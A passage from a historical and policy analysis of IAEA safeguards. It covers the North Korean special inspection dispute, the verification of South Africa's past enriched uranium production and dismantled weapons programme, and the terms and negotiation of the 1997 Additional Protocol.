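Inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from its small Soviet-supplied research reactor than it admitted, which would have yielded at most a few tens of grams of extra plutonium. Or it might have taken more rods out of the larger reactor it had built itself, which could have yielded several kilograms. American officials suspected that North Korea had replaced much of the larger reactor's fuel during a shutdown in 1989. Albright gives a range of 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, but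 warns that such estimates may be high because nobody wanted to be caught underestimating.

The waste could help settle this. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, the declared 100 grams would have left about 20 cubic metres, and 10 kg about 2,000, most of an Olympic swimming pool. That much radioactive liquid has to be stored in tanks, which are hard to hide from satellites.

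### Two suspected waste sites

In September 1992 the agency used North Korea's open invitation to visit two places at Nyongbyon. It lost interest in one, which turned out to be unrelated to nuclear work. The other was a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory, where the officials saw one storey containing some military equipment. Albright writes that they had not yet received the satellite photographs of the building and had no equipment that could have detected a hidden basement.

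Early American photographs showed the building with two storeys. In later ones, earth piled around the lower storey hid it from view. The pictures also showed trenches between the building and the laboratory, which suggested buried pipes.

A second set of photographs showed an outdoor site with a distinctive pattern of round and square holes in concrete. Inspectors knew the pattern from a waste store at Tuwaitha in Iraq, which served a reactor from the same Soviet supplier. In the later pictures, soil, trees and shrubs covered the North Korean site, and the road to it was gone. North Korea had instead declared a nearby waste store that was almost unused.

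The agency could now name a specific location, which it had been unable to do in Iraq before the war. It wanted to return to the building, see the lower floor and take samples there, and to do the same at the buried site. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November, it asked to do this informally, under the invitation. Blix thought that would be easier for North Korea to accept and "less dramatic than a special inspection". The North Koreans replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be normal, and over the next two months they refused the visits altogether.

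### The request and the refusal

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites, along with further records. The Board of Governors considered the request at a closed session later that month. Rich Hooper, a former IAEA official who had worked on the North Korean inspections, says in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* (2005) that the staff presented their own measurements first and then the satellite images, which stunned some members into silence.

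On 25 February the Board decided, without a vote, that access to the sites was "essential and urgent", and called on North Korea to grant it without delay. North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT. Blix replied that withdrawal takes three months and that the agreement applied in the meantime, but North Korea said it could not receive inspectors.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. Blix's report to the Board listed the articles North Korea was breaching, all of which concerned co-operation and access, so the finding did not depend on proof that any plutonium was missing. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons.

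### Military sites and a rival's photographs

North Korea argued that the two sites were military, unrelated to nuclear work and therefore outside the IAEA's authority. It also objected that the agency was acting on intelligence from the United States, which it called a "belligerent party" and accused of fabricating the information. It said that accepting the inspection would legitimise American espionage and begin to expose all its military installations, one by one.

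North Korea also accused the agency of bias. The United States and South Korea had just resumed a large joint military exercise, and nobody was inspecting American bases in the South for nuclear weapons. North Korea maintained that further talks and ordinary inspections could have resolved the discrepancies if the agency had not first raised them with other governments.

The IAEA replied that it had found the discrepancies in its own samples and in what North Korea had told it. Once those discrepancies had cast doubt on the initial report, it could not ignore information about possible waste sites. A state could not exempt a place from inspection simply by calling it military or putting military equipment in it. The agency said it was interested only in what lay under the building's floor, and offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples.

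North Korea had some reason to fear espionage, since the Korean War had ended in an armistice rather than a peace treaty and the photographs came from an adversary's satellites. But the agency was using the photographs only to decide where to look. If the United States had invented the waste sites, samples from the basement would have been the quickest way to expose it, and the agency had already shown during its September visits that it would drop a site when the suspicion proved wrong. North Korea's objection would have been much stronger if the agency had had no measurements of its own.

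Until the dispute, some Board members had held that the agency should not use third-party information at all. Hooper says the February meeting amounted to tacit acceptance that it could. The staff would give nothing in return for such information, and although they might act on information they could not confirm independently, they would not draw a safeguards conclusion from it. Myron Kratzer, who had represented the United States in the INFCIRC/153 negotiations, adds on the same panel that the agency's own staff should judge whether such information is plausible, preferably staff from countries other than the one that supplied it.

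At talks in September 1993, North Korea demanded that the IAEA apologise for acting on "false information from the third country" and rescind its Board's resolutions, according to the agency's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993).

### Why special inspections stayed rare

In the Belfer Center's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, counted only two attempts at a special inspection up to November 2010. The second was in North Korea. The first was in Romania in 1992, after the fall of communism, when a new government let the agency examine plutonium experiments that the Ceaușescu government had hidden. That inspection attracted little attention, and the agency had results within about four months.

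The drafters of INFCIRC/153 seem to have expected special inspections to be used more. According to David Fischer's history of the IAEA, quoted in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), even the Western European delegations, which wanted tight limits on routine access, accepted that these limits would not apply to a special inspection that the state or the Board had approved. Kratzer remembers special inspections as one step in a graduated series, to be taken when routine inspections had not settled a question.

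Perricos says that nobody used the clause because a request implied that the agency suspected the state. When Blix raised special inspections at the Board in February 1991, a group of developing countries resisted, and the Board took a year to agree on a text. Bailey, in *Challenge Inspections*, quotes the Board as reaffirming the right to "additional information and locations", but Dembinski regards the result as a compromise that left the extent of the right unsettled. The Board also said that special inspections should be rare. Heinonen argues that they should be rare because most states co-operate, and that the agency should not hold back when one doesn't.

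The agency also doesn't need the procedure when a state co-operates. South Korea and Libya had both broken their reporting obligations, but they gave inspectors the access they asked for, so the agency never had to invoke the procedure. It is therefore needed mainly for states that are likely to refuse. A refusal has to go to the Board and perhaps the Security Council, where the outcome depends on whether governments will back the agency. In North Korea's case, the Council called for compliance in May 1993, but China opposed sanctions.

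### The reactor core

Measuring the fuel still in the reactor was another way to work out the quantity of plutonium. North Korea said that almost all of this fuel had been there since the reactor started in 1986. The rods should have shown about eight years of irradiation if that was true, and much less if North Korea had replaced the core in 1989. Irradiation varies across a core, so the IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred rods from known positions.

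In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the fuel without the measures the agency had requested. It had said the job would take two months, but it worked around the clock with a new machine and had removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. It offered to let inspectors take rods from the storage pond afterwards. The inspectors declined because nobody could then tell where in the core each rod had been. By 2 June the agency had lost the chance to select the rods it needed.

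The crisis ended that October with the Agreed Framework, a deal between North Korea and the United States. North Korea froze its main plutonium facilities and IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor them, but the agency still could not investigate what had happened before 1992. Seventeen rounds of technical talks made no progress on the main questions. In December 2002 North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

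The agency needed only a few samples from one plant to show that the initial report was wrong, despite North Korea's denials. To work out what a correct report would have contained, it needed access to the waste and the fuel, both of which North Korea controlled. The legal right to a special inspection did not give the agency that access, but it did make North Korea's refusal a breach that the Board could act on. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) acknowledges that the agency had never been able to verify the report of May 1992.

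## South Africa, 1991–1993: checking a history from operating records

IAEA inspectors were reading old logbooks in South Africa while others were wiping glove boxes at Nyongbyon. South Africa had joined the NPT in July 1991 and submitted its initial report on 30 October. The report listed hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, all from a single plant that had by then closed. Inspectors could weigh and sample everything on the list, but to check whether it was complete, they had to work out how much the plant had ever made. Most of the evidence for that was the plant's own records.

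The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, had asked for this check in September 1991. The agency appointed a team of senior safeguards staff, who worked alongside the inspectors doing ordinary safeguards work. By September 1993 those inspectors had made 22 missions, roughly one a month, and inspected individual sites more than 150 times, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

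### The plant and its interruptions

The pilot enrichment plant, known as the Y-plant, stood at Valindaba, near Pretoria. It mixed uranium hexafluoride gas with hydrogen and spun the mixture through small fixed tubes. Each stage slightly raised the share of uranium-235 and passed the gas to the next, in a chain called a cascade. The leftover uranium, which has lost much of its uranium-235, is called depleted uranium or "tails".

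Stumpf (1995), who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), gives the plant's history. The full cascade first ran in March 1977 and produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen and the plant stopped. It restarted in April 1980, but a cascade takes months to reach full enrichment, and it produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. For the second half of 1986 the plant made low-enriched uranium for the Koeberg nuclear power station. It closed for good on 1 February 1990.

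Anyone calculating the plant's total output had to account for these interruptions accurately. They were also the obvious periods to check for hidden production, since the plant could have made unrecorded uranium during a falsely recorded shutdown.

### What the team asked for

The AEC first offered the Y-plant's operating records. The team welcomed them but judged them insufficient, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). South Africa agreed to provide much more.

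| Record | Use to the team | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material at both enrichment plants | Amounts and enrichment of the product, and transfers to other plants | Poor measurements of depleted uranium |
| Feed and product registers | Uranium entering and leaving the cascade | Only as good as the entries |
| Availability of the plant, its cascades and stages, with operating settings | When the plant could have produced, and how much | Hard to interpret without the plant's staff |
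| Electricity consumption | A check on whether the plant was running | Available only from 1980 |
| Yearly figures for material unaccounted for (MUF) | The operator's own estimate of its losses | Too uncertain to use |
| Past flows of material, including imports | Other uranium that might have fed the plant | No shipping documents |

The electricity data therefore covered everything after the accident but none of the first production run, in 1978 and 1979, which supplied the uranium for South Africa's first bomb.

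The team was lucky to have most of these records. A comprehensive safeguards agreement requires a state to keep records for only five years, which in 1991 would have reached back to 1986. Many of the South African records went back to the mid-1970s. If South Africa had kept only the required records, the team could not have reconstructed the first eight years of highly enriched uranium production from the operators' logs.

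The team had far too many paper records to read in full. It checked records at random for overall consistency, then examined in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. A random check is a fair test of the records' general quality, but it could easily miss a few falsified weeks. The detailed reviews covered the periods where such weeks were most likely.

South Africa also withheld from the team the shipping documents for natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium it had bought abroad. It had bought the uranium while other countries were restricting nuclear trade with it, and it wanted to keep the suppliers' names confidential. The missing documents could have mattered a great deal, because a cascade fed with low-enriched uranium can make much more highly enriched uranium in the same time than one fed with natural uranium. Another plant has already done some of the enrichment.

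The records the team could examine supported the AEC's statement that the imported low-enriched uranium had gone into fuel for Koeberg, and its analysis of samples found no sign that any of this uranium had gone through the enrichment plants. The team could answer the question about production without learning who the suppliers were, but it still had to rely largely on South Africa's own accounts for the quantities imported.

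### Counting the uranium-235

Enrichment creates no uranium-235, so the team could draw up the usual material balance for that isotope alone, over the plant's whole life. If the team could measure the uranium-235 in the feed and the tails, it could calculate how much should be in the product and compare that amount with the declared stock.

South Africa has never published how much highly enriched uranium it made, but it released enough other figures for outsiders to estimate the amount. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, did this in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1994). According to Cochran, the plant left about 371 tonnes of tails. Natural uranium contains 7.11 g of uranium-235 per kilogram, and the tails contained 4.56 g on average, so each kilogram of tails had lost 2.55 g. Over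 371 tonnes, that comes to about 945 kg of uranium-235. Some of that went into reactor fuel and some into filling the cascade each time it started up. Cochran estimated that about 750 kg ended up in the highly enriched uranium made for weapons.

The weak point is the average of 4.56 g of uranium-235 per kilogram of tails. The AEC had measured its enriched uranium carefully but barely measured the tails, which it considered almost worthless. Operators had filled the storage cylinders in layers, and the uranium-235 content varied from 0.2% to 0.6% over the years, so a sample from one part of a cylinder was a poor guide to the rest. (Stumpf counts more than 270 cylinders, Cochran about 600.) The AEC put the uncertainty in the average at 0.71 g per kilogram, one standard deviation. For 371 tonnes of tails, that is 263 kg of uranium-235, and the usual margin of two standard deviations is 526 kg,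 or 21 significant quantities.

The team's own balance for the Y-plant, reported in September 1992, showed an "apparent discrepancy", and so did its balance for a second, larger plant that made only low-enriched uranium. The IAEA did not publish the size of either discrepancy. The AEC said publicly that the 526 kg uncertainty was more than five times the actual discrepancy at the Y-plant, which puts that discrepancy below about 105 kg. Cochran guesses that it was at least 88 kg, because otherwise the AEC would have said "more than six times".

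A gap of that size is well within the measurement error, but it is also around four significant quantities, or about two bombs of the South African design. The AEC said the missing uranium-235 was in the tails. Cochran had pointed out in a draft, *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1993), that better measurements of the tails could just as easily widen the gap.

The operator's old MUF figures did not help the team, which took them but left them out of its evaluation. The AEC had calculated them each year for its management board, mainly to keep track of the money tied up in its most valuable product. Managers had been unwilling to stop production and drain the equipment for a proper stocktaking, and they lacked instruments to measure the uranium still inside it.

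### Rebuilding fifteen years of production

The team's enrichment specialist, recalling the work in the PNNL series, goes further than the official report and says that no useful uranium-235 balance was possible, because almost all the material was in the tails. So he asked how much highly enriched uranium the plant could reasonably have produced, given how it had actually run, rather than how much uranium-235 was missing.

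The operating records showed which parts of the cascade were working, under what conditions, and for how long. From this he could estimate the output in each period. He then allowed for losses, which were unusually large and hard to predict at this plant because the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen and the plant's own materials. The team did the calculations for all fifteen years with hand calculators.

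The team also needed people who knew the plant. The AEC made available operators who had learned by experience how it behaved, and scientists who had worked on its chemical problems. The specialist says the team would have had no chance without them. An outsider reading a logbook might see a drop in output but would not know whether it was normal for a plant of this kind.

He also gave his own figure before he learned what South Africa had declared. An analyst who knew the declared figure could have reached it without meaning to cheat, by choosing slightly higher estimates for some of the many uncertain losses.

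After the 1992 report, members of the team made four more visits, largely to work on the discrepancy at the Y-plant. They went back over the records of specific production runs and the shutdowns between them, examining "many thousands" of records in all. The AEC supplied copies of several thousand, and technical reports on the chemical losses. By September 1993 this work had substantially reduced the discrepancy. The IAEA thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's output was consistent with the uranium fed into it, and that the declared highly enriched uranium was consistent with the plant's production capacity. The discrepancy at the larger plant was still unresolved. The team had given it lower priority because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

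### A weapons programme missing from the 1992 report

On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. Two members of the IAEA team were at the Atomic Energy Corporation that day, following up their work on whether South Africa's lists of nuclear material and facilities were complete. Six months earlier, the agency had reported finding no evidence that the lists were incomplete, and its report had not mentioned weapons.

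The conclusion about material has held up because South Africa took the uranium out of its bombs before it declared its inventory. Armscor, the state arms company, had melted down the bomb cores and returned the last of the uranium to the AEC on the night of 5 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. The uranium from the bombs was therefore in the AEC's store when South Africa drew up its initial report, and the report listed it.

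Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to reveal the rest. He says the NPT applies only from the date a state joins, and that the General Conference had asked about material and facilities, not about programmes that had already ended. Stumpf chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, so he was defending his own decisions, but his reading fits the agreement fairly well. It requires a state to list its material and facilities in the initial report, but not to disclose that an ingot was once part of a bomb.

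That argument doesn't cover the answers South Africa gave when the team asked about particular places. At Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, the team found a corrugated metal building with a large concrete ramp on the floor. Its hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. South Africa had in fact dug two shafts there in the 1970s for a nuclear test and, according to Stumpf, put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them in 1987. The team took samples and reported no evidence that the site had been used to test nuclear explosives, which was true because South Africa never carried out the test it had built the site for.

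The team also visited the abandoned Building 5000 at Pelindaba, which the AEC said its reactor group had used for experiments with nuclear chain reactions. South Africa had done such experiments there, but their purpose was to develop a bomb. The AEC described a third site, on the Cape coast, as the planned location of a research reactor. It didn't mention that the reactor might have made plutonium and tritium for weapons.

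The main weapons factory, the Circle building, was not on the 1992 list of places visited. Armscor had removed walls, dug up the concrete floor of the uranium workshop and cleaned the rooms until radioactivity fell to background level. In his 1994 study for ISIS, a Washington research institute, David Albright quotes an Armscor official as saying that they wanted the building clean enough that they could plausibly deny the programme had existed. South Africa let the team into every place it asked to see, but the team could ask only about places it knew of.

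An accurate account of the uranium gave the inspectors a strong hint about the programme that South Africa was trying to hide. Perricos, who was on this team too, says in the PNNL series that nobody would have made so much highly enriched uranium just to fuel the country's one research reactor. Cochran's figures support this. He estimates that the reactor needed about 11 kg of uranium-235 a year at full power, so the roughly 650 kg that South Africa had presumably declared would have lasted about 60 years. Perricos says he was relieved when de Klerk announced the programme, because otherwise the IAEA would have had to do so.

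### After the announcement

The team visited the Circle building the next day. Nuclear weapons experts joined the team for longer visits in April, June and August, and its task grew to include the history of the programme, the destruction of the bombs and the conversion of the factories. It saw a storage vault built for bombs, a disused coal mine that had held the first bomb, and many other places that had not been part of the earlier inquiry.

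The IAEA could also now trace the uranium through the weapons programme. Armscor's dismantling records were detailed enough to compare with the AEC's accounts, and the team audited the transfers and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium the AEC had supplied for weapons had been returned. The team checked the other bomb parts by comparing construction logbooks with handwritten dismantling lists and checking the identification numbers on the pieces that remained. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague who could read the Afrikaans papers spent about four days doing this in a vault.

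But many records no longer existed. South Africa had begun destroying components and design papers in 1992, while the team was auditing the enrichment plants. On 17 March 1993 the president ordered the programme's documents destroyed, and staff finished on 23 March, the day before his speech. Jodi Lieberman, a former US government official who wrote a chapter of Sokolski's *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014), puts the total at more than 12,000 documents. She reports the explanation that the outgoing government wanted to keep weapons knowledge from its successor, the African National Congress, but finds it odd that a government seeking credibility would destroy the evidence before the IAEA could see it.

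Some gaps did not come from the shredding. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices, because staff regarded it as ordinary metal. There were also no records of how Armscor had taken apart the first bomb, which it had kept for demonstration.

Bomb designs are dangerous to keep, so the IAEA could not simply object to destroying records. Its team recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining revealing drawings and parts, keep the archive for three months in case of further questions, and then destroy that too. Perricos remembers filling large trucks with papers and burning the papers in the desert. This protected the designs, but later reviewers would have to rely on the notes and conclusions of the people who had seen the originals.

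The papers South Africa shredded were mostly about how to build a bomb. Their loss mattered less than their number suggests, because the central question was how much uranium was available to build one, and the enrichment plant's logs, which covered that, survived.

### Reasons to believe the logs

Lieberman doubts that the surviving records deserved so much confidence. She asks whether the poor accounting for tails was a deliberate attempt to create just enough uncertainty to hide some uranium. She also writes that the AEC had told staff to lie to inspectors about undeclared facilities, and that former employees risked losing their retirement money if they talked too much. At the time, the CIA questioned whether the declaration was complete, while US State Department analysts thought the evidence fitted both an honest declaration and a dishonest one.

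The ruse is hard to reconcile with the dates. Operators were neglecting the tails in the 1970s and 1980s, when South Africa was refusing to put the plant under safeguards. They kept their logs to run a difficult plant, and their managers needed to know how much weapons material it was making, so understating the output would have deceived only their own side. The same motive explains why the records were poor for material the AEC didn't value, such as the tails.

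Someone could still have forged a new set of logs in 1990 or 1991. South Africa would not let the originals leave the country, but the team worked on them there and took samples of the paper and ink. According to Perricos, the FBI and agencies from other countries dated the samples independently, and all got the right dates. The enrichment specialist had never doubted the logs, because after reading them for a while he could recognise the habits of individual clerks, which he thought nobody could fake.

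Having several kinds of record also mattered, because an entry in old ink could still be false. The plant made about 100 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, and each bomb used about 55 kg. To hide a bomb's worth by inventing a shutdown, a forger would have had to remove more than six months of production from the product register, the feed register, the stage logs and the electricity data. Skimming a little each month would have been easier to hide, because small amounts could pass as chemical losses. The reconstruction might have missed this, and the IAEA has never published the margin of error that would show how much could have gone undetected.

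Finally, the team could compare the records with physical evidence. It analysed large numbers of uranium samples and had a standing invitation to go "anywhere, any time, any place" (Stumpf's version adds "within reason"). North Korea refused visits that might have explained the discrepancies in its account, whereas South Africa responded to the same kind of question with more records, staff and access. Although South Africa had misled the team about its past, its openness about the plant let the team test the claim about uranium without relying on anyone's honesty.

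The physical checks continued long after the 1993 report. South Africa eventually weighed and analysed the tails cylinders. Lieberman says this took several years and accounted for more of the missing uranium. Olli Heinonen, in the next chapter of the Sokolski volume, describes staff opening tens of thousands of waste drums and scanning the contents for uranium, which took well over a decade. The IAEA did not reach its wider conclusion, that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use, until 2010.

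## The Additional Protocol: access beyond declared material

Inspectors could go almost anywhere in South Africa because its government had chosen to let them. North Korea made a similar offer but withdrew it when the IAEA most needed access. The agency could request a special inspection, but doing so amounted to an accusation. It needed an ordinary way to visit places where a state had declared no nuclear material, preferably before a problem arose.

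After the discoveries in Iraq, the agency spent several years reviewing its methods. It could make some improvements under its existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority. The Board of Governors set up a committee in 1996 to negotiate that authority and approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) on 15 May 1997. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the text. A state adds the protocol to its existing safeguards agreement, and the protocol prevails where the two conflict.

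Several phrases in the Additional Protocol are hard to understand without knowing who wanted them. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs the arguments from the committee's records.

### A wider declaration

Besides its nuclear material and the plants that handle it, a state with an Additional Protocol must declare many of the other things it would need for a secret programme.

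The state must supply a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, including the building's use and, if the use doesn't make them obvious, its contents. Under this rule, Iraq would have had to describe each building at Tuwaitha in writing. One weakness is that the state draws the site's boundary itself, although it must include buildings that provide essential services, such as waste treatment. The agency can also ask about work outside the boundary if it thinks that work is connected with the site.

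The declaration also covers research on enrichment, reactors, reprocessing and other parts of the fuel cycle, even if the researchers use no nuclear material. The state must declare this research if the government funds, authorises or controls it. For other research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information, and only on the most sensitive subjects, such as enrichment and reprocessing. The declaration does not cover research on a bomb's explosives or electronics, because these are not part of the fuel cycle.

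The state must declare factories that make certain equipment, such as rotor tubes for centrifuges. It must also declare uranium mines, stocks of more than 10 tonnes of uranium that is not yet pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, and its plans for the next ten years of nuclear development. Most of this is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, with an update by 15 May each year.

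Each quarter, exporting states report every shipment of listed equipment or material, including what they sent, how much, and where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the details, and that state has 60 days to answer. This gives the agency two governments' accounts of the same shipment. A state that wants to hide an import therefore depends on the exporter not reporting it, which is quite possible if the goods were smuggled or the exporting state has no protocol.

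### Where inspectors may go

The protocol calls its visits "complementary access" rather than "inspections", the term used in the older agreement. The type of location determines what inspectors may do.

| Place | When the agency may ask | What inspectors may do | If the state can't provide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on a nuclear site | Selectively, without needing a specific question | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, attach seals | The protocol allows no substitute |
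| Declared places elsewhere with nuclear material, such as mines and waste stores | Selectively, without needing a specific question | Look around, count items, measure and sample material, take environmental samples, read records of the material | The protocol allows no substitute |
| Dismantled nuclear plants | To confirm that they are still out of use | The same as on a nuclear site | The protocol allows no substitute |
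| Other declared places, such as research laboratories and equipment factories | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, read relevant production and shipping records | The state must try to satisfy the agency by other means |
| Anywhere else the agency names | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples, then look around and measure radiation if the samples don't settle the matter | The state must try to offer adjacent places or other means |

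The access described in the last row is much weaker than that in the first. Inspectors would have needed a question about Iraq's declaration before they could visit a place like Tarmiya, the supposed transformer factory in Iraq. Their first step there would have been to take samples, not to ask about the electricity supply.

The agency decides whether a question exists and can raise one using any information it has. Brazil wanted to limit such visits to "significant" inconsistencies. The committee refused, because a state could then have blocked a visit by disputing whether the inconsistency was significant. The state gets a chance to explain first, unless the agency thinks the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

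### Twenty-four hours, or two

The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and what the inspectors intend to do. If they are already on a site for an inspection, it can cut the notice for another building there to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. Visits take place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. The state may send escorts, provided they don't delay the inspectors.

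IAEA staff had first proposed that inspectors already on a site should not have to give notice. They argued that an inspector who asked what was behind a door in a control room could hardly be told to come back the next day, although access to a locked building next door might reasonably take longer. Egypt wanted at least 48 hours' notice for every visit, and Syria and Saudi Arabia suggested that 72 might be needed. Some of these proposals reflected a practical difficulty, since the state's own escorts might not have permission to enter a building without nuclear material.

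The staff could cite trials of the new methods, in which inspectors who asked for access to another part of a site got it within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The trials show that a co-operative operator can grant access at short notice, but they are much weaker evidence of what an operator with something to hide would do with two hours' notice.

The protocol doesn't define "exceptional circumstances", and the agency alone decides when they apply. Japan accepted the phrase on the understanding that it meant something like "hot pursuit". The agency's staff found that reading too dramatic and wanted the phrase to cover cases where an inspector sees something on a site and doesn't understand it.

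### Samples from places without declared material

Short notice is more useful if inspectors can also take environmental samples. With two hours' notice, an operator may be able to remove a few instruments from a workshop, but is unlikely to be able to remove every trace of uranium.

The wipes that contradicted North Korea's declaration were samples of this kind, but they came from a declared plant. The protocol extends sampling to places with no declared material, where inspectors may also collect air, water, soil and vegetation. It also provides for sampling across a wide area, which might reveal a plant at an unknown location, but the agency can't use that method until the Board approves the technique and the procedures.

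The IAEA's network includes 26 qualified laboratories run by 13 countries and the European Commission, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report to its General Conference. The agency regularly compares the laboratories' results to check their accuracy. Some laboratories are also developing ways to date individual uranium particles, much as analysts dated the plutonium from Nyongbyon.

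### Selective checks

The IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" seek to verify the additional declarations. States wanted this limit partly because some thought the agency already checked nuclear accounts too mechanically, without asking whether each check was useful. States also wanted it because they were about to open private companies to inspectors, and many of those companies had never dealt with a nuclear regulator.

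Japan, Brazil, Egypt and others wanted to allow access only when the agency had a question to resolve. Australia, the United States and several European states objected that this would miss the main lesson of Iraq, which was that secret work might be going on next to declared work without raising any question. The compromise let the agency choose places freely where the state had declared nuclear material, and required a question everywhere else.

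The committee never defined "mechanistically" or "systematically", and some delegates apparently saw no difference between them. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that the agency should not verify the new declarations the way it verifies nuclear accounts, by checking every one enough to support a statistical conclusion.

Suppose a fuel factory stands on a site with 60 buildings, and the state has hidden a small laboratory in one of them. Inspectors can't go through the buildings one by one, and if they picked three at random, they would have a 5% chance of finding the laboratory. They would do better to choose a building for a reason, such as a satellite photograph showing heavy new ventilation on a building declared as a store for spare pipes. Germany suggested random sampling, but the United States objected that this was the opposite of choosing selectively, and the committee dropped the idea.

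A well-informed choice of building gives the agency much better than a 5% chance, but nobody can calculate how much better. Although the agency can calculate the probability that sampling cans of plutonium will reveal a theft, its confidence about buildings depends on how good its information is and how sensibly its staff use it.

### Managed access

A state can ask for "managed access", a visit under agreed restrictions, for three reasons: to stop the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The first reason matters because inspectors come from many countries and might see dangerous information. Germany told the committee that keeping centrifuge designs classified had been one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever adopted, and it wanted to make managed access compulsory.

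Several states also wanted to protect anything "classified" or related to "national security". The Netherlands replied that a state could then label whatever it liked as classified, and the committee left both terms out.

In the pipe store on the imaginary site, the inspectors might find a machine under a sheet. The operator asks them not to lift the sheet or take photographs, saying that a competitor would pay a good deal to see the machine. The state is entitled to decide that the machine is commercially sensitive. The inspectors need to know whether anyone has been handling undeclared nuclear material in the building, not how the machine works. If they can swipe the floor, the benches and the outside of the machine, and measure the radiation around it, they may be able to leave the sheet in place.

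If those checks would not settle the question, the sheet can't stay as it is. Under the protocol, managed access must not prevent the agency from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The committee's records show a general understanding that the agency decides what is necessary. So although the state decides what is secret, the agency decides whether it can do its job without seeing it. Each side can frustrate the other, and some later disputes were about this.

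A state may tell the IAEA in advance which places are likely to need restrictions. IAEA staff said this had worked easily in the trials and helped avoid surprises. But the protocol sets no deadline for such a request, and Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the records on how the two sides are to agree on restrictions when inspectors give only two hours' notice.

### Three sources of information

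The protocol gives the agency more information to weigh each year. The state's reports now include the wider declaration, and the agency's field results include findings from complementary access and samples from places without declared material. The agency also uses outside information, such as satellite images and trade data, to help test both.

Analysts first check whether the state's reports are consistent with one another, then compare them with the other two sources. In the pipe-store example, the declaration gave the building's use, a satellite image showed ventilation that cast doubt on it, and a visit could settle the matter. None of the three would have been much use alone. Without the declaration, for example, analysts would have had no stated use to compare the ventilation with.

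Complementary access accounted for about 6% of the IAEA's field verifications in 2018. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, inspectors made 183 such visits that year, up from 140 in 2017, out of 3,011 verifications in the field. That is an average of fewer than two per state with a protocol. Inspectors therefore do not check most of the wider declaration on site in any given year, and the agency relies on the other sources to decide which parts need a visit.

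### What the broader conclusion adds

The agency's wider yearly finding, which it calls the "broader conclusion", is that *all* nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. Among states with comprehensive agreements, only those with an Additional Protocol in force can receive it.

To reach it, the agency must evaluate everything it knows about the state's nuclear work, carry out whatever complementary access it thinks necessary, and address every anomaly and inconsistency it has found. It must then have no indication of undeclared material or activities that it judges would raise a proliferation concern.

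The broader conclusion is still drawn from an absence of evidence. During the negotiations, Germany argued that nobody could determine the absence of something. IAEA staff replied that this should be possible at a specific location, but that they did not claim to do it for a whole state. The broader conclusion does cover a whole state, so it has to depend on how hard the agency has looked and how well the evidence fits together. Inspectors knew much less about Iraq in 1990, when nobody had systematically compared its declarations with outside information.

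Protocols have spread faster than broader conclusions. In 2007, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, 82 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, and 47 of them (57%) had the broader conclusion. By 30 June 2025, 138 states had both, and 75 (54%) had the broader conclusion for that year.

A state can also lose the conclusion through no fault of its own. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency could not draw it for Ukraine in 2025 because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some of Ukraine's declared material, although they found no cause for concern.

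The IAEA draws no conclusion about some states. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency lists 15 such states with comprehensive agreements for 2024. All had an old form of the "small quantities protocol", an arrangement for states with little or no nuclear material. This form suspends the state's duty to send an initial report and the IAEA's right to inspect. These states probably have nothing to hide, but the IAEA has decided that it can no longer draw a conclusion about them on that basis.

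### Different inspections for different states

The broader conclusion also allows the agency to reduce some routine inspections. If the agency is confident that a state has no secret reprocessing plant, it has less reason to worry about the theft of spent fuel, since the state could not extract the plutonium. According to JAEA, the agency had reduced inspections in 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion in 2024.

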